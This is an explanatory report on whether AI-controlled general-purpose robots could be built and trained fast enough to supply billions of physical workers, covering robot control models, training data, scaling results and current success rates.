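# Could General-Purpose Robots Be Controlled and Built Fast Enough to Supply Billions of Physical Workers?

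## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A general-purpose robot can do many different manual tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each one. It need not look human, though many of the companies trying to build one have chosen a humanoid design. Billions of people do physical jobs, and today's robots can do only a small part of that work. Some researchers expect this to change within a few years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do people's thinking work at a competitive cost.

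The strongest version of the argument is that once AI matches human thinking, it will soon control robot bodies well too. A robot that can do a manual job and costs about as much as a car would earn back its price within months, so investors would rush to build more, partly by converting car factories. The number of robots would climb into the billions. Robots would then staff the mines, foundries and factories that make more robots, and physical production, which has always been limited by the supply of human workers, would double every year or faster. This last stage is usually called an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth of physical production once machines can make more machines without human labour.

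The claim is about what would happen once AGI exists, so a person can accept all of it whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2050.

### Where the claim comes from

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, set out an early version of the claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. Shulman said that hands are probably the scarcest part of a robot workforce. Factories make robot hands in very small runs, partly because nobody has the software to use them well. Advanced AI would supply that software, and a converted car industry could then make perhaps a billion human-sized robots a year. Until enough robots existed, people would do the manual work, with an AI directing them through a phone and headset. Much of what a factory pays workers for is looking and deciding, which the AI could do.

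Shulman returned to the subject a year later in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, whose introduction describes "a rush to build billions of" robots. Some economists grant that AI could do every mental task but assume that it will never have a capable body. Shulman replied that controlling a body is itself a mental task. Their objection therefore has to be about the bodies themselves, for example that machines will always take years to earn back the resources used to build them.

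In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, added rough estimates of cost, demand and factory space in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He thought production could reach a billion robots a year within about five years, but only if robots "can truly substitute for human jobs". He expected lower demand if their work stays clumsy, and acknowledged that safety standards or a public backlash could also reduce it.

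*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. First, people would work under AI direction. Then factories would run without human labour, and eventually there would be nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of atoms. A whole set of factories would copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than a single robot copying itself, as is commonly imagined.

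The most recent version is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used US government records of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder also gave the fullest argument that an AI able to do thinking work could control machines. He argued that an AI that can do every remote job must be able to do mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and that a system with those skills has what it needs to run a machine. This conclusion follows almost automatically from his definition of AGI as an AI that can do every remote job, because steering a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. It is less clear whether an AI that excels at code, mathematics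 and office work is anywhere near meeting that definition.

These writers assume different amounts of help from AI. Shulman relies on a vast supply of AI engineers to improve designs and manage every stage of production, while Binder assumes no new technology. But all of them start their calculations from the point where robots can already do the work, so their forecasts could be wrong even if the calculations are right.

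### One grasp, from camera to motor

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) gave a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence tasks such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that its makers took a network that could already interpret images and text and trained it further to produce movements. It has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

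The model that controls the robot receives images from cameras, some with a view of the whole scene and some on the robot's wrists, and the position of every joint from sensors. It also receives an instruction, such as "pick up the sweet potato", from a person or from a second model that breaks the job into steps. Instructions leave out many details, such as how to grip the handle when opening a fridge door, so an image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, with the gripper in the right place.

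All of this goes into the policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Here the policy is the neural network, which uses recent observations up to time *t* to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements from *t* to *t + H*. Robots of this kind often carry out only the first part of the chunk before the policy takes in new images and predicts again, so the next chunk can allow for changes such as the potato rolling.

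The commands in the chunk are targets for the joints or the gripper. When the target is a gripper position, software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there. Electronics at each joint then drive a motor until the joint reaches its angle. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, so a precision gearbox called a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. The motor and its gearing together form an actuator. The actuators move the arm, the gripper closes around the potato, and the arm lifts it off the table.

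The grasp can go wrong at any of these points. An arm may block the camera's view, the policy may aim a centimetre too far left, or a worn gearbox may stop a joint short of its target.

A person can also stand in for the policy, watching the camera images and steering the arms remotely. Companies use this method, called teleoperation, both to get work done and to record examples for training. Binder points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons have operated through machines. He takes this as evidence that hardware is not the bottleneck. It is good evidence that a mechanical body under competent control can do some skilled work, but much weaker evidence about cheap bodies working round the clock, because, as Binder notes, remote control made economic sense only where a person could not be present.

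### Scripted arms and robots that decide

The grasp described above is very different from what most factory robots do today. A FANUC welding arm joins the same two pieces of a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program every motion in advance and arrange the production line so that each part arrives in the same place. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reserves the term "autonomous" for robots that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. That definition excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in use. Manufacturers made roughly 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and very few of them are the kind of robot the claim requires.

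Autonomy is also different from generality. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, decides for itself how to grip each book, bottle or bag of sweets it picks up, but it does only one kind of job, from a fixed position, in an area that people stay out of. In the rare cases it cannot handle, it calls for a person. This is an intervention, which means that someone must step in because a robot is stuck or has failed. A general-purpose robot would need transfer, the ability to do a task with new objects, in new places or on a new body without retraining. Rivière and Denain call the lack of transfer the main bottleneck.

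For the claim to hold, buyers must be able to move the robots between jobs cheaply, and the robots together must cover most of the work. They do not all have to be humanoid. The head of the humanoid maker Figure, quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, sees a choice between millions of different robots for particular tasks and one humanoid that does them all. Binder, however, imagines a mix of robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and arms on wheeled bases, and Forethought also expects designs to move away from the human shape.

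### Seven links

For the strong claim to hold, all of the following must be true.

1. A policy can do varied work, including tasks, objects and rooms that were not in its training.
2. Interventions are rare. If every robot needed six minutes of help an hour, one person could look after at most ten robots, and a billion robots would keep a hundred million people busy at any moment.
3. Hands, joints and batteries survive long hours of real work.
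4. There is enough computing power to run a very large fleet at once, and it responds quickly enough to catch a slipping object.
5. An hour of robot work costs less than an hour of human work, after the purchase price, repairs, electricity, computing and human help.
6. Factories and their suppliers can make robots by the hundred million.
7. Robots can do nearly all the work of making more robots, including the mining, the machine tools and the new factories.

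The consequences of failure differ from link to link. Without a capable control policy, there is no great demand for robots, so the capacity of car factories hardly matters. A shortage of factories or gearboxes delays the robots, perhaps by many years, but does not prevent them. If only the last link failed, human workers could still build billions of robots over time, but there would be no industrial explosion. The cost link depends heavily on the others. A robot that wears out after one year instead of three triples the hardware cost of each hour it works, and every human intervention adds the wages of the person who intervenes.

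Some of these links are about software and others are about machines, and software improvements spread faster. Shulman used computer chips as an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A better program makes every existing chip more useful at once, whereas a better chip design takes months to produce and does nothing for the chips already installed. Similarly, an improved control policy could reach every compatible robot within hours, while an improved gearbox helps only the robots that get one. According to Forethought, a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but even a perfect humanoid design would take years to reach its first million robots.

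The software links also depend partly on machines, because training a policy takes data about physical tasks, which is expensive to collect. Better AI might in turn speed up the building of factories. Denain and Rivière leave that possibility out and assume ordinary human engineers, managers and workers throughout, while Shulman expects AI to direct every step. This difference accounts for a good part of the gap between fast and slow forecasts.

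### What a doubling time means

Forecasts of the last link usually give a robot doubling time, which is how long it takes for the number of robots, along with the machines that make them, to double. Suppose the world has one million general-purpose robots. Ten doublings would bring the total to just over a billion. That would take ten years if each doubling took one year, and sixty if each took six, which is Forethought's figure for the most recent doubling of the world's robots of all kinds. Half of the final total would be added during the last doubling, so the fleet would be small compared with a billion for most of that period.

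A steady doubling time gives exponential growth. In an industrial explosion, growth is faster than exponential because the doubling time shrinks as robots become easier to make. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about six and a half years instead of ten.

### Who disputes which links

Shulman, Todd and Binder think the whole chain could hold, and some in industry are confident about its first links. Scientific American reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke in March 2025 of "a few-years-away problem". Brooks disputes the policy link in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, and objects elsewhere that supply chains and customer support do not grow by themselves. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January 2026 that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough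 to be useful, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Denain and Rivière assume capable robots for the sake of argument and look for the limits in factories and reducers. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from Binder's technical series, most economists expect AI to raise growth by a few percentage points at best.

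## How do robots learn to move, and is there enough data to teach them?

Most robot policies learn by copying people. While a person teleoperates a robot, a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces movements similar to the recorded ones. Language models also learned by copying people, but from text that was already online. Nobody had been recording joint movements in bulk, so robot companies have to produce their own training data. The main dispute over the first of the seven links, a policy that can do varied work, is whether they can produce enough.

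### From camera images to a movement

Physical Intelligence's models are a good example because the company has described them in unusual detail. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built the first, *π0*, on PaliGemma, an image-and-text network with three billion parameters. Because this part, called the backbone, is pretrained, the robot doesn't have to learn from scratch what a mug or a shirt looks like. The team added a network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, to produce the movements. They trained the two together on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering 68 tasks on seven kinds of robot, and on a public collection with data from 22 robots.

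π0.7, from April 2026, keeps this layout but has a larger backbone (four billion parameters) and a larger action expert (860 million). It also has a short memory. Each of up to four cameras supplies as many as six past frames, taken a second apart, so the policy has some record of what the robot has just done.

The output is an action chunk of 50 steps. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so a chunk usually lasts one second. For a robot with two six-jointed arms, each step contains 14 target numbers, one for each joint and gripper, so the whole chunk contains 700.

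A network trained to predict the 700 numbers directly fails when people do a task in more than one way. If half the operators reach round a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises its average error will aim between the two and knock the bottle over. Black and colleagues instead used flow matching, a technique also found in image generators. It starts from random numbers and shifts them little by little until they form one plausible movement.

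To train the network, a computer takes a recorded chunk A and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture along with the camera images, joint positions and instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, A − ε. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, but their rule for producing movements only works with this one.)

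When the robot is at work, it has no recorded movement to aim for, so the computer starts with fresh noise. The network predicts a direction, and the computer shifts all the numbers a tenth of the way along it. The computer repeats this until ten shifts have turned the noise into a movement. For example, if the right target for a joint is 4 degrees and its random starting number is −2, the direction is 4 − (−2) = 6, so each shift adds 0.6 and ten shifts lead from −2 to 4. In practice the direction changes along the way, because many movements are still possible while the mixture is mostly noise. Depending on the random start, the movement may go round the left or right of the bottle. π0.7 needs only five shifts.

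### Moving and computing at the same time

On one data-centre chip, the simplest version of π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to produce a chunk. Adding memory and pictures of the next goal raises this to as much as 127 milliseconds, long enough for more than six steps of movement. The arm would move in jerks if it stopped to wait for each new chunk, so the robot keeps following the old chunk while the computer produces the next.

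The new chunk then has to join on to the old one, but it is based on images that are already a few steps out of date, and it might go round the other side of the bottle. Physical Intelligence's solution is real-time action chunking. The computer gives the model the steps that the robot will carry out during the wait, and the model generates the rest to follow on smoothly from them. To prepare π0.7 for this, Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, during training.

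The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 steps before it switches to a new chunk, so its movements are fixed for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds at a time. That is quick enough for folding laundry but slow for catching things, since a dropped glass falls almost 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds.

### Why copying people stalls

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains the main weakness of imitation. Every policy makes small errors, such as putting the gripper slightly to one side when handling a shirt. The error leaves the shirt in a position that no demonstration contained, so the policy is more likely to make a second, larger error, which takes it even further from its training data.

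If a task takes 50 small movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. The success rate is even lower when one error makes the next more likely. Good demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so they seldom show a robot how to recover from one. Black and colleagues dealt with this by training first on a large mixed collection, which included mistakes and corrections, and then on a smaller set of good demonstrations. According to Physical Intelligence, demonstrations alone can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

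The company addresses this with a method called Recap, which adds two kinds of experience to the demonstrations. First, an operator watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong, so the recording shows how to recover from a mistake this policy actually makes. Second, the robot practises alone and the training software works out which movements helped, which is called reinforcement learning, or learning from results.

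When a robot fails a task, it can be hard to tell which movement caused the failure. A robot may fail to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle earlier. Recap therefore trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete. If the estimate falls from 300 to 250 after a movement, the movement helped; if it rises to 400, the movement did harm, even if the failure came later. The software labels every recorded movement as good or bad and trains the policy on all of them. When the robot is working, the software prompts the policy for good movements, so the policy can do better than the recordings it learned from.

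On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by half or more. In espresso making, practice on the robot also more than doubled the success rate, so without it the robot had failed more than half the time. The trained models succeeded in over 90% of attempts, and one made coffee from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Physical Intelligence has since supplied models to partner companies.

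Recap still produced a separate specialist for each job, whereas a general-purpose robot needs one policy that learns from all this practice. Ai and colleagues largely achieved this with π0.7 by training it on recordings of the specialists at work. Each recording was labeled with its speed, its quality from one to five, and any mistakes. At run time, the robot's instructions specify a fast attempt of quality five with no mistakes. The single model matched the specialists at coffee, boxes and laundry, and was faster at the last two.

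The labels also made poorer recordings useful. The team trained eight versions of the model to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings or all of them, each with and without labels. Adding poorer recordings could make the folding worse without labels, but with them performance kept improving as the data grew. Companies can therefore use failed and clumsy attempts they would once have thrown away, so the supply of usable data is somewhat larger than the number of good demonstrations.

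### New arms and new tasks

The hardest test of transfer in the series used a pair of UR5e arms, industrial machines much longer and heavier than the arms on which the company had recorded most of its laundry folding. π0.7 had trained on other tasks with the UR5e, but never on folding with it. It folded a shirt in 80% of attempts with the help of generated pictures of each next stage. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged about 375 hours of experience steering robots, tried the same task on the same arms for the first time and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts.

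π0.7 had also changed its technique. On the small arms, operators tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the policy brought the gripper straight down, which suits the larger arms better.

The operators made only 30 attempts between them, so the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way. They also had no warm-up and would presumably have improved with a day's practice. The result therefore doesn't show that the policy folds as well as a skilled operator can, but it does show that a skill recorded on a cheap, easily steered arm can transfer to an industrial one. If that holds generally, a mixed fleet of arms, wheeled robots and humanoids could share the same data.

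Robots succeed less often as tasks get further from their training data. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rate is often above 90% on tasks it has trained on, and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. The model needs help with longer new tasks. It failed when told only to cook the sweet potato in the air fryer, but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. The team then used the spoken steps to train a second model that gives the instructions automatically.

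It is hard to tell how new such tasks are. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included another arm opening an air-fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is very close to the potato task. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are new, and argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces. The distinction may not matter to a buyer, but it matters a good deal for a forecast, because if robots succeed mainly at tasks similar to those in their training data, somebody has to collect data similar to nearly all of the world's manual work.

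### Predicting pictures first

The main alternative to a vision-language-action model is a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next. Some teams start from a network that has learned to generate video instead of one that has learned to describe pictures, because videos of cloth folding and water pouring contain a lot of physics that captions leave out. The world model predicts how the scene should look a moment later, and the policy works out which movement would turn the current image into the predicted one.

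π0.7 borrows from this approach, since the image generator that draws its goal pictures is a small world model. Ai and colleagues found that training went much faster when the policy had such a picture, because it then only had to infer the movement between two images. The pictures also helped the robot to go against habit. The training data contained food going from the fridge to the microwave and never the other way. When the team asked for the reverse, the goal pictures were critical to success.

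Predicting images takes a lot of computing, though. The image generator has 14 billion parameters and takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips to produce one set of pictures, about ten times as long as the policy takes to produce its slowest chunk of actions. The robot therefore gets new pictures only every four seconds, or when its instruction changes, and keeps moving in the meantime. A predicted image can also look right but be a millimetre off, which may be enough to make the robot lose its grip.

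Generalist, a robot-learning company founded partly by people who worked on the first vision-language-action models, thinks the choice between language and video pretraining matters less than it seems. In a post on world models, it calls both a "crutch" for companies that don't have enough data about physical work. Generalist trained about 99% of the parameters of its model, GEN-1, from scratch.

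### A hundred thousand years

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

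Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he disagrees with the optimists about when. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within two, five "or even 10 years". He also said that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data.

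The 100,000-year figure comes from a comparison with language models, and nobody knows how many hours of data a competent robot would need. Goldberg thinks robots need more data than language models, because physical skill is more complex. But they may need less, partly because a robot model can start from a backbone that already recognises objects. People also learn to move with far less experience, since a twenty-year-old has been awake for only about 117,000 hours, or 13 years. People have a good sense of touch and a brain that evolution has prepared for the job, so this doesn't show that today's networks could learn as quickly, but it does show that learning physical skills doesn't always take 100,000 years of experience.

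A second sign of the shortage is how little computing power is used to train robot models. Epoch AI estimated that, as of August 2025, training leading models for manipulation (handling objects) typically took about 1% as much computation as training the largest AI models in other fields. That figure includes the training of the existing models that robot models are built on, so the share for robot-specific training is even smaller. The largest robot-specific training effort in a subset that Epoch AI examined, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or five thousand times as many.

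Many of the strongest robot models come from labs that also train the largest language models, so a lack of chips can't explain why robot models use so little computing power. Epoch AI thinks that scarce data is a key constraint and that hardware may be another. The 1% figure is approximate because Epoch couldn't estimate the computation for many systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics. If enough data became available, labs could use perhaps a hundred times more computing power for robot models without waiting for new chips, which makes the fast forecasts somewhat more plausible.

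### What half a million hours bought

In November 2025, the company Generalist declared that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

The post's main evidence is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data D:

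L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next movement, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to each set of tasks. The exponent α determines how much more data it takes to reduce the error. Halving the error would take four times the data if α were 0.5, and about a thousand times if it were 0.1. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early on as data was added, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

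A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish its job, so the company also tested real robots. More pretraining raised the success rate when the robots had only 5.6 hours of data on the task. The best success rates, up to 99%, required both the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of data on the task.

Five months later, the figure had fallen from 550 hours to about one. Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, having trained it on over 500,000 hours of data. The company used three tasks to compare GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a model that had no pretraining.

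| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. People wearing cheap devices recorded all of the pretraining data, and none of it came from robots. The model learned about both the task and the robot's body from the hour of robot data. Generalist describes these tasks as simple. It adds that some others it attempted did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need more than 99% to be useful.

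In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can learn a task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into a 30-second memory, like an example in a chatbot's prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small rounds of training on five minutes of data, its success rate rose to 83%.

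The robot could also improvise. After training on five minutes of data on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana when given one instead. When given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl.

Skild AI, another robot-software company, has reported a similar ability for longer tasks. According to NVIDIA, which supplies technology to Skild, the S1 model can be shown one video of an unfamiliar job, such as potting a plant, and then complete about 66% of the steps, against 9% for a comparable system. Even at that rate, a job with twelve such steps would go right the first time less than 1% of the time, so finishing it depends almost entirely on how well the robot detects a failed step and tries again.

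On Goldberg's measure, half a million hours is only 57 years of data, about 1,750 times too little. So either his measure is too strict or the tasks are too easy to test it, and probably both. Generalist's results show that a robot can do a short, well-defined job very well with far less data than a language model needs, plus a little extra data for that job. They don't yet show one policy doing thousands of different jobs at that standard, which the claim about billions of robots requires. Still, the trend across the three models is the optimists' best evidence. In nine months, the data needed to reach a useful starting level on a new task fell from hours to seconds.

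### Where more hours could come from

Companies have five main sources, and they differ in price and in what they leave out.

| Source | What an hour costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An hour of an operator and of a robot | Natural speed and, often, the feel of contact |
| Handheld grippers and other wearable devices | An hour of a person, plus a cheap device | The robot's own reach, weight and motors |
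| Ordinary video of people | Almost nothing, if the video exists | Exact finger positions in three dimensions, and forces |
| Simulation | Computing time, once engineers have built the scene | Accurate friction, bending and small contacts |
| Robots at work | Little, if the work pays for the robot | Jobs that robots can't yet do |

Teleoperation gives the most exact record because the computer stores the position of every joint, but it is slow. Generalist attributes this to the operator's poor view, the delay in the controls and the lack of force feedback. People using handheld grippers move at a normal pace, and a company can send out thousands of grippers without building any robots. The drawback is that human and robot bodies differ, though GEN-1's results suggest that about an hour of robot data can make up for this on a simple task.

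YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count. But a flat picture of a hand shows only roughly where each finger is and doesn't directly measure how hard it presses, and Goldberg doesn't expect this problem to be solved in the foreseeable future. Physical Intelligence was more hopeful in December 2025, when it reported that robot models get better at learning from human video as they grow. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise the largest academic pool of robot data, takes a position in between. He told Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, that human data is no "silver bullet" and that fine control will still require a lot of robot data.

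Better sensors can record some of what video lacks. The RH20T dataset, which Davison also describes, combines images with force, touch and sound for more than 110,000 robot sequences, including plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. In these tasks the robot has to adjust its force after contact begins, and camera images often don't show what has changed.

Simulation has worked well for training robots to walk, fly or do backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because success depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The model GEN-1.5 partly avoids this problem. Its pretraining included no simulated data, yet a demonstration recorded in a simulator was enough to prompt a real robot to do the task. The demonstration only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned how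 real objects behave.

The last source could grow fastest. Goldberg describes a flywheel in which robots do paid work, the work produces data, and the data improve the robots and help them take on related jobs. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. He recommends combining learned policies with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to get such robots working before the data exist. Pertsch also expects the cost of data to fall rapidly once robots earn money while recording it.

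### How long would a fleet take?

If a year of data means 24 hours a day, 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. Collecting that much would take nearly 1,700 years at Generalist's late-2025 rate of 10,000 hours a week, or about 11 years if that rate doubled every year.

A fleet of robots could collect the data sooner. Tesla plans to have its Optimus humanoids practise in large numbers at what it calls an "Optimus Academy". If 10,000 robots each practised there for 20 hours a day, they would record 73 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's total in 12 years.

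| Robots recording 20 hours a day | Time to record 877 million hours |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 years |
| 100,000 | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 44 days |

The data gap closes quickly once there are a million robots, but someone has to pay for those robots before the data exist. If they can already do enough useful work to cover their cost, the fleet can grow and collect data without subsidy. Otherwise, investors must pay for robots that only practise, and for the people who repair them and reset the task after each attempt.

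People with recording devices could also close the gap without any robots. At 2,000 hours a year each, about 440,000 people could record 877 million hours in one year, or 44,000 people could do it in ten. At an assumed $20 an hour, wages would total about $17.5 billion, before the cost of devices and data handling. That is a lot for a start-up but modest for an industry that expects to sell billions of robots, so if hours of this kind were all that was missing, a lack of money would not delay the industry for long.

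Developers would then have to train a model on all this data. In November 2025, Generalist's training system could process 6.85 years of experience per day. At that rate, a single pass through 100,000 years of experience would take 40 years. With a hundred times the computing power, roughly the gap that Epoch AI found, it would take about five months.

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that every hour of data is equally useful. Factories already have thousands of robots working round the clock, but Goldberg thinks little of their work is worth recording for training, because a welding arm repeats one motion all day. Ambi's machines had gathered 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million packages, about twenty times as much as the largest general dataset he cites. That data made them better at sorting and helped them learn to stack, but it could teach them little about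 a task as different as folding a shirt.

Ai and colleagues removed a fifth of π0.7's robot data in two different ways. The model still did well on short tasks it had not trained on when they removed a random fifth, but did much worse when they removed the fifth with the greatest variety of tasks. Generalist likewise found that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume.

Recap's gains came from robots repeating the same job many times, which exposes rare mistakes. Repetition mainly makes a robot more reliable at a job it already does, whereas varied experience helps it learn new ones. A million robots moving boxes in similar warehouses could record 877 million hours in 44 days, but those recordings would teach them very little about plumbing. To learn general-purpose work, the fleet would have to spread across many kinds of workplaces early on, while the robots are still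 bad at most of the tasks there.

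## What can robots do unattended today, and how often do they fail?

Autonomous robots already haul ore, inspect pipes on the seabed and pick mixed goods in warehouses with very little human help. They are much less reliable in places that haven't been set up for them. In results from September 2026, humanoids made by the company Figure finished 56% of the chores they attempted in unfamiliar homes, even though they had practised those chores elsewhere.

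### Fourteen tasks in five grades

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks from industry, the home and navigation. For each task they looked for the best robot of any shape, then gave the task one of five grades.

| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
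| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting parcels; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a few places | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
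| Production deployment | Commercial work that pays for itself | Picking warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |

Success rates and speeds are available for some of these tasks, though most of the numbers come from the companies that make the robots or their software.

| Task | Success rate | Speed | Who supplied the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to a person's | Roboticists, in interviews |
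| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | A person's | CATL, the battery maker using the robots |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of a person's | DYNA Robotics |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | 95% | A quarter of a person's | Figure |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About a fifth of a person's on simple items | Physical Intelligence |
| Folding jeans and other harder items | 75% | A tenth of a person's or less on jeans | Physical Intelligence |
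| Using a key and other "Robot Olympics" tasks | 52% on average | A fifth of a person's with the key | Physical Intelligence |

The strongest result comes from warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan takes goods out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles each item at close to human speed, but gets more done than a person over a long day because it takes no breaks. Warehouse deployments of this kind generally succeed at least 99% of the time, where success means moving an item without damaging it, but that figure doesn't measure Vulcan specifically. Boston Dynamics' Stretch seems to unload heavy boxes from containers faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to each container.

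Estimates of how fast robots sort parcels conflict. Figure's humanoid turns each parcel so a scanner can read its barcode, then moves it to another conveyor belt. Rivière and Denain watched an hour of unedited video and judged the robot about four times slower than an average worker. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports 4.05 seconds per parcel and describes this as approaching human speed. If both are right, an average worker sorts about one parcel a second, which seems too fast to keep up for long. At Figure's pace, a 95% success rate leaves about 44 mishandled parcels an hour for a person or another machine to catch.

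DYNA's robot folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, or about one every 100 seconds. The claim that this was 60% of human speed seems doubtful, because it implies that a person needs a full minute to fold a napkin, but the run is still good evidence of endurance. DYNA's robots later folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing a quality check. The napkins and towels were simple and uniform, whereas a household robot would have to handle whatever is in the laundry basket.

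Cables are harder because they bend and twist while the robot holds them. Researchers achieved 100% success with four kinds of rigid plug, at 27 seconds per plug, but the sockets were easy to reach. CATL's claim of 99% success at human speed is one of the most impressive on the list because its humanoids handle connectors on flexible cables. No robot had tried the full test of connecting three kinds of cable inside a cramped PC case so that the computer starts.

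Robots were much further from being able to assemble furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove in all the screws. The robot worked with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for it to grip.

Robots have learned some delicate skills sooner than some experts expected, but they perform them unreliably. The roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges, had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts across the challenges. Google DeepMind's robot learned to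 lace a shoe from 2,000 demonstrations and succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version of the task, it succeeded 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

Navigation is the most mature area. Thousands of autonomous trucks haul loads at remote mines. Wheeled robots have delivered Uber Eats orders in parts of Japan for nearly two years, travelling at about 7 km/h, although they occasionally get stuck in the road. Underwater drones inspect cables and pipes up to 300 metres deep. Their makers publish no failure rates, but Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that reliability is well above 99%.

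### Controlled places, forgiving tasks and the problem of transfer

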